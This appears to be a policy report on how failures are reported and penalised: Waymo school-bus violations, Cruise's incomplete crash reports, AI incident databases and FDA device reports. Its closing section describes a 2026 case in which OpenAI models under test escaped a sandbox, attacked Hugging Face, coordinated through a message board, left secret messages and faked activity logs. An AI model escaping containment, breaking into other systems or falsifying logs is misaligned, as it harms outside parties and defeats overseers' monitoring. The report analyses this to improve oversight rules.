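| Who counted | What they counted | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Waymo | Citations linked to the software fault, 25 September to 14 November 2025 | 12 |
| Austin school district | Violations from the start of the school year to 20 November 2025 | 19 |
| Austin school district | Violations to mid-January 2026 | 24 |
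| Atlanta public schools | Violations | 6 |

*Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses* (Ekbatani, 2026) gives the January figure, and *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (Claims Journal, 2026) gives the Atlanta figure. Austin's total may be higher only because Waymo's cars drove more miles there or because more buses there have cameras.

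Austin ISD complained that five of the first 19 violations it recorded came after a letter from Waymo on 5 November saying that software updates were in place. These five are weak evidence that the fix failed, because Waymo was still installing it until 17 November and some of the cars may have been running the old version. The five more violations that Austin recorded between 20 November and mid-January are better evidence. They came at a rate of about 0.6 a week, compared with 1.5 before, though school holidays account for part of that fall. The update may have helped, but cars were still passing buses after it was installed.

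One of the later cases had a different cause. On 12 January 2026, a Waymo with nobody inside stopped for a bus in Austin and sent a query to a remote assistant, a person in Michigan who advises the cars, about whether it was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Five other vehicles also passed the bus. These details come from NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account by the federal accident investigators.

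A police officer could write the same ticket for the September cars and the January one. In September the software misjudged the situation, while in January the car stopped and sent a query to a human assistant, who gave the wrong answer. The September problem needs new code. The January problem may need better training for assistants, a clearer picture on their screens, or a rule that the car stays put when its camera data conflicts with the assistant's answer.

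On 6 November 2026 NHTSA opened a new inquiry into whether the recall had worked. It said that most of the incidents it had identified took place after 17 November 2025, the day Waymo finished the update. The total is confidential, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026), and without it the word "most" is hard to interpret. The faulty software was in wide use for only about two months before the fix was complete, and the period afterwards may have been much longer. If there were 20 incidents in the eight weeks before the fix and 30 in the 30 school weeks after it, 60% would have come after the fix even though the weekly number fell from 2.5 to one. NHTSA has not found that the fix failed, and Waymo says it has made further improvements and received no citations since March.

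### Why traffic tickets revealed more than crash reports

In the school bus cases, enforcement revealed more than the incident record did, the opposite of what one might expect. NHTSA's incident record covers only collisions, and by Waymo's account none of these cars hit anyone, but they could be ticketed anyway. Cameras recorded the violations automatically, and a ticket takes far less work than a lawsuit or a disciplinary hearing, so violations were unusually likely to be both detected and pursued.

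On 23 January 2026, a Waymo hit a child near a school in Santa Monica, California, causing minor injuries. NHTSA opened another investigation five days later. This time, a report under the Standing General Order prompted it, as the order intends, according to NHTSA's *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026). The order is good at collecting reports of collisions, including minor ones, but it was never meant to collect close calls.

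The lack of collisions is also poor evidence that passing a bus is safe. If each of the 12 cited cars had a one-in-ten chance of hitting someone, there would still be about a 28% chance that none of them did. A regulator that waited for a crash before acting could have let many dangerous events happen first.

The tickets were probably too small to deter Waymo. At $300 each, the figure Bot Mutiny gives for Austin, 20 of them would cost $6,000. But they were valuable as information, because they gave the district dates, places and video that it could show to Waymo and federal officials.

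This depended on circumstances that many AI failures lack. Passing a stopped school bus was already illegal, and the district had installed cameras to catch human drivers who did it. Nobody can ticket a driverless car for confusing other drivers in a way that no law forbids. Waymo's own monitoring detected the first case 25 days before the federal investigation began. A reporting rule that covered serious traffic violations as well as crashes could have brought that case to NHTSA without a journalist or a bus camera.

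### Notices of noncompliance in California

For years, police in California had no good way to deal with a driverless car that broke a traffic law, because there was no driver to ticket. A Los Angeles Times article in the Miami Herald (2026) said such cars had "gotten away with it". New state regulations based on Assembly Bill 1777 changed this on 1 July 2026. An officer who sees an apparent violation can now issue a notice of noncompliance to the manufacturer, according to California DMV's *Notice of Autonomous Vehicle Noncompliance Reporting Requirements* (2026). The officer can tell the car's remote operator that the notice is coming.

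Unlike a ticket, a notice leads the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) to investigate and decide what the company must fix. If the company can't fix the problem, the DMV can restrict, suspend or revoke its permit, The Washington Times (2026) reports. For a company with thousands of cars, that is a much more serious threat than a $300 ticket. But a notice is only an allegation until the DMV has decided what to do about it.

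California also collects some data that NHTSA does not. California DMV's *Autonomous vehicle permit holders in California logged more than 9 million test miles* lists miles travelled, crashes, notices of noncompliance and cases in which a driverless car gets stuck. Companies testing cars must also report hard braking. This is defined as a deceleration of more than 5 metres per second squared that lasts at least half a second and cuts the car's speed by at least 3 metres per second, or about 7 mph. Reporting hard braking is a simple way to find near misses without relying on anyone's judgement.

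The braking rule would still have missed the school bus incidents. It applies only on roads with a speed limit of 35 mph or more, and only during testing, not in commercial service. More importantly, the Waymo cars failed by moving when they should have stayed still. The notices are a useful addition because a near-miss rule based on one kind of movement will miss failures of another kind.

The number of notices per mile will depend partly on the police, since an officer has to see the violation and know that the procedure exists. Comparisons between companies would favour those that drive mostly where there are few patrols. A state that wanted a steadier measure could use fixed cameras, like those on Austin's buses, and count how often each company's cars met a stopped bus as well as how often they passed one.

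### Cruise and the incomplete crash report

The Standing General Order depends on companies to describe their own crashes, and in 2023 Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, reported a crash without mentioning that its driverless taxi had dragged a pedestrian. On the night of 2 October, a human driver in San Francisco hit the woman and threw her into the taxi's path. The taxi hit her and stopped, then tried to pull over with her underneath and dragged her about 20 feet. She survived with serious injuries.

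Cruise filed the reports that NHTSA then required one day and ten days after a crash, but did not mention the dragging in either. Company staff also met state and federal officials the day after the crash and tried to show them a video. Quinn Emanuel, a law firm that Cruise hired to investigate, found that the staff had not pointed out the dragging and that a poor internet connection had probably kept some officials from seeing it clearly. The staff had expected the officials to notice it in the video without being told.

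The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October, citing the danger to the public and the company's misrepresentation of safety information. In 2024, Cruise agreed to pay $1.5 million to NHTSA for the incomplete reports and $112,500 to California's utilities regulator. It also admitted to federal prosecutors that it had submitted a false report to influence an investigation, and agreed to a $500,000 criminal fine.

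These fines were for what Cruise told the authorities, not for hitting the pedestrian, whom a human driver had hit first. The owner of the New York Stock Exchange paid a similar penalty for reporting an intrusion late. Someone reading only the list of fines would learn about Cruise's honesty but very little about its software. The explanation of the fault came from a recall of 950 cars in November 2023. The software had mistaken the collision for a side impact, and it was programmed to pull over after side impacts.

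The fines against Cruise make other companies' crash reports more believable, which matters because a regulator can't send an inspector to thousands of crashes a year and has to take most reports on trust. The settlement with NHTSA also required Cruise to report its mileage and its cars' traffic violations, which the Standing General Order doesn't require. The sanction therefore added data missing from the incident record, although General Motors stopped funding Cruise's taxi service in December 2024, leaving little to measure.

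### When disclosure is the cheaper choice

According to NHTSA, companies that report late, incompletely or untruthfully can face a civil penalty of up to $27,874 per violation per day, with a maximum of $139,356,994 for a related series of violations. One report filed 30 days late could cost up to $836,220. Whether this is enough to deter a company depends on what it would lose by reporting truthfully.

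Let *D* be the cost of disclosure, such as a recall, lost customers or a suspended permit. Let *F* be the extra penalty for hiding the failure, and *q* the chance that it comes out anyway. A company that hides the failure then expects to lose *q*(*D* + *F*), so disclosure is cheaper only if

F > D × (1 − q) / q

To deter concealment, the penalty must exceed the cost of disclosure if the truth has an even chance of coming out. If the chance is one in ten, the penalty must exceed nine times that cost, so NHTSA's maximum would be enough only when disclosure costs less than about $15.5 million. Losing a permit in a large city could easily cost more than that.

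Cruise's fines totaled about $2.1 million, and they look small compared with the loss of its California business. Cruise's experience suggests that disclosure harms a company more when someone else reveals the facts than when the company volunteers them, whereas the formula treats the harm as equal. Regulators who might have accepted an explanation of a software fault had less reason to trust a company that hadn't mentioned it. Other companies may therefore have learned more from the suspension than from the fines.

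Raising *q* is often more practical than raising *F*. Cruise had little chance of keeping the dragging secret, since it was on video and emergency workers had found the woman under the car. Bus cameras had a similar effect in Austin. For failures without witnesses, a regulator could check a random sample of driving logs against the company's reports.

A regulator could also lower *D*, as aviation regulators do when they waive penalties for pilots who report honest mistakes. NHTSA can't lower it as much. It can waive a fine, but if a report shows that a car may drag someone after a collision, the company still has to fix the car or take it off the road. That expense gives the company a reason to describe a crash as vaguely as it can, so NHTSA needs to check that reports are complete as well as on time.

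The five-day deadline introduced in 2025 may help with this. Companies had told NHTSA that the earlier one-day limit made inaccurate reports more likely, and a company with more time to review the video and the car's data has less excuse for leaving something out. NHTSA also justified the change by saying that most companies call it promptly after a serious crash, but Cruise was in contact with the agency within a day and the agency still didn't get a full account.

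## Public AI incident databases and medical-device reports

Companies that run driverless taxis must report their crashes, but most other companies that build or use AI must report only the most serious failures, if any. Independent groups and the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, keep public databases of some of the failures that companies don't have to report. Medical devices are an exception, because American law has long required manufacturers and hospitals to report dangerous faults in them, and many of these devices now use AI.

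### Databases built from news stories

McGregor (2026) describes in *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem* how he started the AI Incident Database in late 2018 because companies kept repeating mistakes that nobody had collected in one place. Anyone can submit a news story through a web form, and editors decide whether to add it. The AIAAIC (AI, Algorithmic and Automation Incidents and Controversies) Repository works in much the same way. The OECD runs a monitor that searches reputable news media. Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026) compare the definitions the three use in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*.

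| Database | What counts as an incident | Near misses |
|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Database | An alleged harm or near harm to people, property or the environment that implicates an AI system | Included |
| AIAAIC Repository | A sudden event that becomes public and causes or could cause harm | Included |
| OECD monitor | An event in which AI leads, directly or indirectly, to harm to health, infrastructure, rights, property, communities or the environment | Not included in the definition |

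The full name of the OECD's monitor also mentions hazards, so it may list some events that could have caused harm but didn't. Such events are probably less common in the monitor than its name suggests, because newspapers seldom cover a failure that hurt nobody. Sidhu and colleagues found no widely used system for collecting near misses involving AI.

News coverage also affects which harms are recorded. Richards, Benn and Zilka (2025), in *From Incidents to Insights*, analysed the AI Incident Database as of 10 March 2025, when it held 962 incidents and 4,743 reports about them. Almost all the reports were in English, and a handful of people, mostly current or former editors, had submitted hundreds each. Seven incidents concerned police use of ShotSpotter, a system that locates gunfire from sound recordings. A small team of editors had submitted many of the reports, so the seven incidents may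 reflect what those editors chose to submit rather than an unusually high failure rate.

A database built from published stories misses events that nobody has written about, but it can show that several events have something in common. Richards and colleagues found 41 incidents involving Tesla crashes, and in several of them the car had hit an emergency vehicle. A single crash into a parked fire truck could be bad luck, but repeated crashes of this kind suggest a failure mode that an engineer could test for.

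Other patterns in the database involve no malfunction. Another 44 incidents were scams or attempted scams, nearly all using deepfakes, which are realistic fake images, video or audio made with AI. In one, scammers posing as the actor Brad Pitt allegedly took $850,000 from a French interior decorator. The software in such cases does what its user wants, so fixing its errors would not help.

### Why causes are harder to classify than harms

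Databases sort incidents with taxonomies, or sets of categories. CSET's harm taxonomy separates tangible harm, such as an injury or financial loss, from intangible harm. It also separates harm that has happened from harm that may happen. The Goals, Methods, and Failures taxonomy instead records what a system was for, what technology it used and what went wrong technically. It marks each label as known or only possible.

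Classifying incidents by harm can group them differently from classifying them by technical cause. Suppose a face-recognition system mistakes one person for another, and the error leads police to arrest the wrong person in one case and locks a customer out of a bank account in another. A harm taxonomy would put these events in different categories, although one correction to the software might prevent both. A lawmaker deciding whom to protect needs categories based on harm, while an engineer needs categories based on cause. The AI Incident Database uses several taxonomies, but according to Sidhu and colleagues, its editors have not applied any of them to every entry.

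Technical categories also go out of date. A list of AI methods written before the invention of the transformer, the type of neural network behind today's chatbots, would now leave most incidents under "other". Revising the list would fix that but make it harder to compare old incidents with new ones.

A bigger difficulty is that news stories rarely explain the technical cause. Richards and colleagues cite several critics who found too little detail for developers to avoid the same mistake, though they don't measure how often a reader could identify the cause. The database's team had planned to ask experts for informed guesses about causes, but by 2025 no incident had one. A 2022 study identified 24 sources of risk behind the first pedestrian death caused by a self-driving car, but it could draw on official investigators' reports, which don't exist for most AI incidents.

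Companies often have the missing details but are reluctant to publish them. McGregor, who had hoped that companies and governments would share their records, blames liability, because a frank account of how a product hurt someone could become evidence in a lawsuit. McGregor suggests that companies collect incidents internally and have their lawyers turn them into engineering requirements. This could make a company's products safer, but competitors and regulators would still not learn what went wrong.

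Sometimes the developer doesn't know about a failure either. In *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, Matias and Zhang (2026) point out that developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, have trouble seeing how those models fail. Even companies that run their own systems miss failures. In a study of generative AI cloud services cited by Sidhu and colleagues, people rather than automated monitors reported 38.3% of the incidents.

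### What happens after an AI incident

Richards and colleagues also looked at who was responsible for the harm. In nearly 45% of the 962 incidents, the same organisation had both developed and used the AI system. In 9.4%, neither the developer nor the user was known, and four-fifths of these cases involved deepfakes.

In 2023 the database's editors began tagging reports that contained an official response from a responsible organisation. By March 2025 they had tagged 163 reports about 48 incidents, or 5% of the total. Richards and colleagues read all 638 reports on those incidents and found that only five of the 163 met the database's own definition of a response (one passage in the paper gives the total as 64). None of the five contained enough technical detail for other developers to learn from.

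Many of the others were comments that journalists or regulators had obtained, in which the speakers often blamed someone else. For example, when a tool for predicting sepsis made far more errors in a hospital than its developer had advertised, a spokesperson said customers could adjust it. The rest were reactions from victims, parents, lawmakers and other people who had not caused the harm.

The study concludes that an identifiable culprit does not make accountability more likely. Organisations that had both developed and used the system accounted for 45% of all incidents but only 33% of those with a tagged response. Cases with nobody identifiable accounted for 9.4% of all incidents but 29% of those with a tagged response. However, the responses in these cases came from other people, so they show public anger rather than accountability. The gap between 45% and 33% amounts to about six incidents,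 which could be chance. It is safer to conclude that companies often didn't explain themselves even when they could be identified.

Legal pressure seems to have improved responses. In seven of the incidents with responses, an organisation had harmed users of a system it both built and ran. Authorities held the organisation to account in three of them, in some cases under existing trade or data law. In the other four, the response was mostly insubstantial, such as a statement or the temporary removal of a feature. The response may also depend on who was harmed. Microsoft published a blog post after its chatbot Tay sent racist messages to the public, but when it harmed another organisation, it opened an investigation within a month. Two incidents at one company are weak evidence, and Richards and colleagues call this finding tentative.

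An incident can also change the law without leading to a penalty. In 2023 pupils at a New Jersey high school circulated fake nude images of female classmates. The police had recovered no images, which made it hard to identify anyone responsible. The case still prompted the state to commit to drafting a new law and two members of Congress to reintroduce a bill against such images. A list of convictions could easily have omitted this case.

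None of this shows how likely an AI incident is to lead to a sanction, because a tagged response is not a penalty. To estimate this likelihood, editors would need to record whether an authority investigated each incident, imposed a penalty or agreed a settlement. Charlotin's database already records the outcomes of cases involving invented citations, but those cases all start in court. Finding the outcomes of 962 incidents in dozens of industries would take much more work.

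### One fault or many incidents

A single AI model can make the same mistake in thousands of places. Sidhu and colleagues list as an open problem whether to count repeated failures as one incident or many, and how to count harm from one model across many people or deployments.

Counting faults and counting harmful events can show opposite trends. Suppose a regulator learns of ten faults in one year, each of which harms ten people in separate events. The next year there are five faults, each harming 100 people. The number of faults has halved, but the number of harmful events has risen from 100 to 500. The counts also differed in Waymo's school-bus problem, where the company linked 12 citations to one software fault and filed one recall.

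*Automating AI Failure Tracking* (Russo, Orlando and colleagues, 2025) describes the AI Incident Database's partial solution. The database classes a new event as a "variant" of an earlier incident if the two closely resemble each other in their causes, their harms and the system involved. It records possible harms that have not yet happened separately, as "issues".

Editors match new reports to existing incidents by hand. Russo and colleagues tested software that could help them by ranking existing incidents on their similarity to a new report. The ranking works well for two reports of the same event, such as the day a warehouse robot punctured a can of bear repellent and put 24 Amazon workers in hospital. It is harder to tell whether two separate events have the same cause, and better text matching can't determine this if neither report explains why the system failed.

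Databases would be more useful if they recorded every known event separately and, where possible, linked it to a fault and a model version. An analyst could then count faults to see how many things need fixing, or events to see how much harm the faults do. Many links would be blank at first, but editors could fill them in after an investigation. Editors could not later separate events that had been merged from the start.

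### Reports on AI medical devices

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has collected reports on medical devices in a database called MAUDE, short for Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience. Manufacturers must report deaths and serious injuries that a device may have caused, as well as malfunctions that would be likely to cause one if they happened again. MAUDE therefore includes some near misses. It also includes mistakes by users, so a report does not mean the device was faulty.

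Babic, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices*, matched 943 reports from 2010 to 2023 to a set of 823 AI devices. Two products accounted for 594 of the reports (63%): a laboratory system that identifies microbes (319) and a blood glucose monitor sold directly to consumers (275). The paper's text attributes more than 98% of reports to fewer than five devices, but this can't be right, because the four most-reported product types in its table account for only 82%.

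These two products are not necessarily the most dangerous, because their manufacturers may report more carefully than others and nobody knows how often people use each device. Many of the glucose monitor's reports described mistakes by users, one of whom had used expired test strips. A platform that relays hospital patients' heart readings had only two reports, but both described emergency alerts that never reached the intended staff.

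Reports on AI devices also left out basic facts more often than reports on medical devices in general.

| Missing information | AI devices | All devices |
|---|---|---|
| Where the event happened | 100% | 90% |
| Whether the reporter was a health professional | 65–73% | 43% |
| When the event happened | 32% | 22% |
| The reporter's occupation | 30% | 13% |

The second row gives a range because of another inconsistency in the paper, which reports 73% although its counts come to 65%. Either way, the gaps make it hard to find out whether a device fails in particular settings. Manufacturers sometimes tried to learn more but couldn't, for example because a customer refused to help or never replied.

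The categories can mislead too. About 91% of the reports were classed as malfunctions and only two as deaths. Both people who died had used the glucose monitor, but relatives said one death was unrelated to it and gave no sign that it contributed to the other. In another case, the manufacturer reported an injury after a heart analysis missed a patient's disease, but later blamed a human analyst, not the software.

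### Why the reporting form misses bias and drift

The reporting rules date from a time when most medical devices were hardware. If a pump stops, a nurse can see that it has failed and describe what happened. But an AI system can fail in ways that nobody could recognise from one patient's case.

Babic and colleagues give the example of a device that gives a patient an 80% chance of having a disease. If the patient turns out to be healthy, the device may still have been right, because one in five such patients should be. A single patient's result therefore can't reveal an error, but something is clearly wrong if the device gives 100 patients the same 80% chance and only 30 have the disease.

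Bias is hidden in the same way. If software misses 10% of cancers in men and 20% in women, a doctor who learns of one missed cancer in a woman can't tell whether the software would have missed it even without the bias. Finding the difference requires comparing the software's results with later diagnoses for many patients of both sexes.

A device's performance can also worsen after it reaches the market. The mix of patients may change (covariate shift), or the relationship between patients' characteristics and their illnesses may change (concept drift). A triage tool developed for a general ward might give poor advice in intensive care even though its code hasn't changed. If doctors find it useless and start ignoring it, they have little reason to file a report, since nothing has broken and nobody has been hurt.

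Babic and colleagues propose that manufacturers update the FDA every three months on significant changes to a device's training data or conditions of use. They also want companies to check whether the device treats similar patients alike. These updates would depend on companies looking for problems and admitting what they found. But they would at least require someone to examine results for whole groups of patients, which individual injury reports cannot do, however many are filed.

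### Newer evidence from recalls and device reports

Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, studied 903 devices that the FDA had authorised by August 2024. Manufacturers had recalled 43 of them. The researchers could not match 22 of the 43 to any report in MAUDE, the FDA's adverse-event database, or to any safety notice from 18 European countries.

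A report was still a useful warning. Manufacturers had recalled 14 of the 52 devices with a matched report in MAUDE (27%), compared with 29 of the other 851 (3%). As with malpractice claims, a report is much better evidence of trouble than the lack of one is of safety. The study matched reports by device and manufacturer names, so it may have missed some. It also didn't require reports to predate the recall, so some may have come too late to serve as warnings.

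A Reuters investigation, *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries* (Tuoi Tre News, 2026), found 1,401 reports from 2021 to October 2025 about devices on the FDA's list of AI products. Only 115 of them mentioned software, algorithms or programming. The others may have concerned ordinary hardware, but some of the people who filed them may not have known that software was involved.

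The investigation's main example was TruDi, a system that shows surgeons where their instruments are during sinus operations. The FDA received eight unconfirmed reports about the device in the roughly three years before the manufacturer added AI in 2021, and at least 100 in the following four years or so, a rise from fewer than three a year to about 25. The AI could be responsible, but surgeons may also have used the device more or become more willing to report problems. Two patients who had strokes have sued. According to the lawsuits, the same surgeon operated on both, so the two cases are not independent evidence about the software. The device's current owner says there is no credible evidence that the AI caused any injury.

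Further review can change how a report is interpreted. Reuters found 16 reports that Medtronic's AI-assisted heart monitors had failed to recognise abnormal rhythms or pauses. Medtronic reviewed them and told Reuters that its device had missed only one abnormal rhythm. It attributed some of the other reports to the way data appeared on a screen, but declined to explain every case. A confusing screen can also endanger a patient, but fixing it requires different changes from fixing a detection failure.

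More recent data on all medical devices suggest that the categories still fit AI poorly. According to openFDA, the agency's public data service, the most common problem in reports from June to October 2026 was an incorrect or imprecise result, with 250,506 entries. That category could include both a biased algorithm and a bad batch of test strips. None of the most common terms refers to bias or drift, and reporters stated 13,293 times that no appropriate term was available. A coding guide from an international group of regulators, IMDRF (2026), now includes a worked example of AI software failing on a chest X-ray, which may make some reports more consistent.

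In March 2026 the FDA launched a single platform to replace its separate report databases. It planned to replace MAUDE in May, according to AuntMinnie's *FDA moves to quickly replace adverse event reporters*. The launch did not change what companies must report, according to Morgan Lewis' *Adverse Events Centralized* (2026). The new platform may make reports easier to find, but it won't contain failures that the reporting rules leave out.

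### Discovering failures without measuring their rate

Critics can fairly object that such data are too unrepresentative to guide policy. A government that divided its safety budget according to the AI Incident Database would favour harms that interest English-speaking journalists and a few editors. Ranking device makers by how many reports they file might penalise those that report most honestly.

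The usual reply is that incident records exist to discover new kinds of failure, not to measure how common they are. Bommasani and colleagues, who favour incident reporting partly for this reason, call it a critical first step toward weighing the costs and benefits of regulation. Discovery needs far less complete data than measurement. If a failure happens 300 times and each occurrence has an independent 1% chance of being reported, the chance of at least one report is 95%. The record would probably reveal that the failure exists, even though it would be useless for counting occurrences. But people won't report a failure they can't recognise, however often it happens. The reply therefore holds for a heart monitor that fails to send alerts but not for a diagnostic tool that slowly becomes less accurate for one group of patients.

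Someone also has to notice a report and be able to judge it. One report to the FDA claimed that software for prenatal ultrasound was labelling fetal structures as the wrong body parts. It mentioned no injury, and the manufacturer's parent company said the report did not indicate a safety issue. A regulator could check the claim by running the software on scans that specialists had already labelled. But Reuters reports that about 15 of the 40 AI scientists in the FDA unit best placed to do such work left or lost their jobs in 2025.

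Policymakers can use these records to decide what to investigate, but they need other data to decide how serious a problem is. A single credible report can justify testing a device, but restricting a class of devices requires an estimate of how often they fail and how much good they do. Making that estimate requires sampling the devices' results and counting their use.

Hospitals are well placed to do some of this. *AI Morbidity and Mortality* (2026) proposes that they hold case reviews of harms and near misses involving AI, including cases where staff used a chatbot the hospital had not approved. Reviewers would reconstruct what the software produced and what staff did with it, then assign someone to correct the problem. The hospital could share an anonymous account with other hospitals. These reviews would supply many of the causes missing from news stories and MAUDE, but only for failures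 that somebody noticed.

Hospitals would have to monitor devices even when nobody has complained to find the others. The FDA (2026) asked in August for public comments on how to monitor medical devices that use generative AI. According to Health Data Management's *ECRI says it will work with the FDA* (2026), the nonprofit ECRI is looking for American hospitals to help develop a way to evaluate AI devices in use. ECRI's Marcus Schabacker also advised buyers to work out how to spot failures and who may switch a device off.

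## Frontier AI models: the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident and the reporting laws

Most of what frontier models do before release happens inside the companies that build them, where outsiders cannot see it. Laws in California, New York and Illinois require those companies to report "critical safety incidents", and the European Union's AI Act requires reports of serious incidents. In July 2026, models under test at OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, broke into the computer systems of another company, Hugging Face. A California official later said that the state's law had not required OpenAI to report the break-in.

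### The attack on Hugging Face

Hugging Face runs a public platform where people share AI models and datasets. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, described an intrusion that an autonomous AI agent carried out from start to finish. The agent reached some internal datasets and several credentials, but the company found no sign of tampering with the models and datasets on its public site. The company did not yet know whose agent it was.

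Five days later, OpenAI (2026) announced that its own models were responsible. Its researchers had been testing how well GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable, unreleased model could carry out cyberattacks. The researchers had switched off the filters that normally block such activity and placed the models in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment without direct internet access. The models got out and broke into Hugging Face to obtain the answers to the test.

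The attack lasted about two and a half days, according to the *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* that the California Attorney General's Office filed against OpenAI in November. The news site Mission Local reports that about 1,200 agents, each a copy of a model working on its own, found a message board that agents were using to coordinate. About 700 of them joined the attack.

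### Testing the attack against the state laws

Later that month, Arnold and Llerena (2026) pointed out in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* that the three states define a critical safety incident identically. Three of the definition's four categories require serious harm to have already happened.

| Kind of critical safety incident | Does the attack fit? |
|---|---|
| Someone gains access to, alters or steals a frontier model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), and this causes death or injury | No, because nobody was hurt |
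| A catastrophic risk becomes real, with more than 50 people killed or seriously injured or more than $1 billion in damage | No, because the damage was far smaller |
| A developer loses control of a frontier model, and this causes death or injury | No, because nobody was hurt |
| A frontier model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to bring out that behaviour, in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk | Arguably |

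The answer therefore depends on the deception category, which applies only if several conditions all hold. In July, Arnold and Llerena thought that the agents might simply have used every available means to solve the task, since no public evidence showed whether they had tried to hide what they did. Evidence that they had came out in late August, when METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, reported that agents had left one another secret messages and faked parts of their activity logs. Faking logs looks much more like an attempt to defeat monitoring than a way to solve the task.

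The exception for tests probably doesn't help OpenAI. Its researchers wanted to measure hacking ability on a set task. As far as Arnold and Llerena knew, the researchers had not designed the test to find out whether the models would deceive them or attack a real company.

Increased catastrophic risk is the hardest condition to meet. California's law lists cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight among the ways a catastrophe could happen, so the attack was at least the right kind of event. But the law is about deaths and damage on a huge scale, and Arnold and Llerena thought a break-in with limited costs and no injuries fell far short of that. Someone could reasonably reply that agents able to break out of one company and into another could do far more damage with a different target, and a stricter regulator might have accepted that argument.

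The deadline makes these conditions harder to apply. A developer has 15 days from discovering a critical safety incident to report it. OpenAI knew by 21 July that its models were responsible, so a report would have been due by 5 August, weeks before METR published its evidence of faked logs. OpenAI may have known about the logs sooner, but officials couldn't check. Arnold and Llerena object that the law makes a company settle difficult questions about deception and risk before it reports, even though reports are supposed to help answer them.

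At a legislative hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow of the Governor's Office of Emergency Services, which receives the reports, said the attack "did not meet the threshold". The agency later told Mission Local that the law "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". That is a fair reason to exclude ordinary breaches, such as stolen laptops and leaked passwords, but a poor reason to exclude an attack by a developer's own model on an outside company. A rule could easily cover such attacks without covering ordinary breaches.

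State senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the law, believes his earlier bill, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have covered the attack. That bill would also have required yearly outside audits. These might have mattered more than a lower threshold, because auditors can find failures that a company has missed or decided not to report.

The public might have learned very little even from a mandatory report. Arnold and Llerena note that the state laws require little more than the date and a short summary. According to Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page, developers and members of the public submit reports confidentially through a portal. The law, as summarised by the California Legislature, exempts reports of critical safety incidents from public-records requests. The agency must also report to the legislature and governor, but with the information anonymised and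 combined. OpenAI's voluntary statement was more informative than anything the law would have made public.

### How the facts came out

The public learned about the attack because Hugging Face noticed it and chose to announce it. A smaller company might have done neither. OpenAI's agents had hijacked a German website in May, but the public didn't learn of it until Reuters reported it in September.

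OpenAI then let METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety research group, examine how the agents had behaved. According to Mission Local, the investigators could look only at the 18 days from 26 June to 13 July, although OpenAI acknowledged that it had detected irregular activity in May. Mission Local also reported that the investigators agreed, at OpenAI's request, not to examine how well its safeguards had worked, how far its security had failed, or how effectively it had investigated and fixed the problem.

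These limits matter for preventing another attack. METR could show that agents had coordinated and falsified logs, which helps researchers who study how models behave, but it couldn't determine whether OpenAI had ignored a warning in May. An overseer would need to know that before deciding whether the company could safely run the next test.

Even who discovered the attack is disputed. In its July statement, OpenAI credited its own security team with finding the unusual activity. The state asserts in its complaint that, by OpenAI's own account, the company realised it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it, days later. The two accounts could be partly compatible if the team had noticed something odd without understanding it. An independent investigator with access to OpenAI's messages and alerts could settle this.

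Members of Congress have had similar trouble getting answers. A company that answers voluntarily can choose which questions to answer. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, also disclosed cybersecurity incidents that occurred during tests. Its first reply did not address whether anyone had noticed unusual activity in the test environments before 23 July, and the Office of Rep. Casar repeated the question in a follow-up letter.

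### Lawsuits, subpoenas and no known penalty

A record of penalties would have contained even less. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, announced a formal investigation in August and served a subpoena on 29 September (California Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI*, 2026). The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer-protection law, confirmed in October that it had subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic.

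Private groups have made accusations too. In February 2026, months before the attack, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had broken California's law by releasing a coding model without safeguards it had promised in its safety framework. OpenAI denied it. In late September, a public-interest law nonprofit sued over the attack, arguing that OpenAI had known its agents were out of control, according to Law360's *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says*.

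Bonta sued OpenAI on 16 November. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that the state wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from them. The state is also seeking civil penalties. OpenAI replied that the lawsuit singles it out for a problem that every major AI company has identified. By early December, there was apparently no penalty.

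| Date in 2026 | What became public | Penalties |
|---|---|---|
| 16 July | An AI agent of unknown origin has broken into Hugging Face | None |
| 20 July | The OECD's incident monitor lists the attack | None |
| 21 July | OpenAI says that its models were responsible | None |
| Late August | OpenAI, METR and Redwood Research publish detailed reports | None |
| 29 September | California serves a subpoena | None |
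| 16 November | California sues, alleging more than 80 losses of control | None |

The entry in the monitor, OECD's *Autonomous AI Agent Breaches Hugging Face Infrastructure* (2026), described what the agent had done and what it had reached, without naming a developer. That was enough for an incident record, but a sanction can't be recorded until an authority knows whom to punish.

OpenAI did face consequences that a list of penalties would leave out. It withdrew the unreleased model from research use. *Top AI companies probing tens of thousands of security incidents* (Mills, 2026) reports that in September OpenAI also paused training of its most capable models until it had better safeguards. A long pause could easily cost a company more than a fine.

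The attack fell below California's reporting threshold, but the state's attorney general could still sue over it. This is unusual, because a failure normally has to pass more tests to be penalised than to be reported. The complaint's caption cites California's unfair-competition and public-nuisance laws, which are much broader than the state's definition of a critical safety incident.

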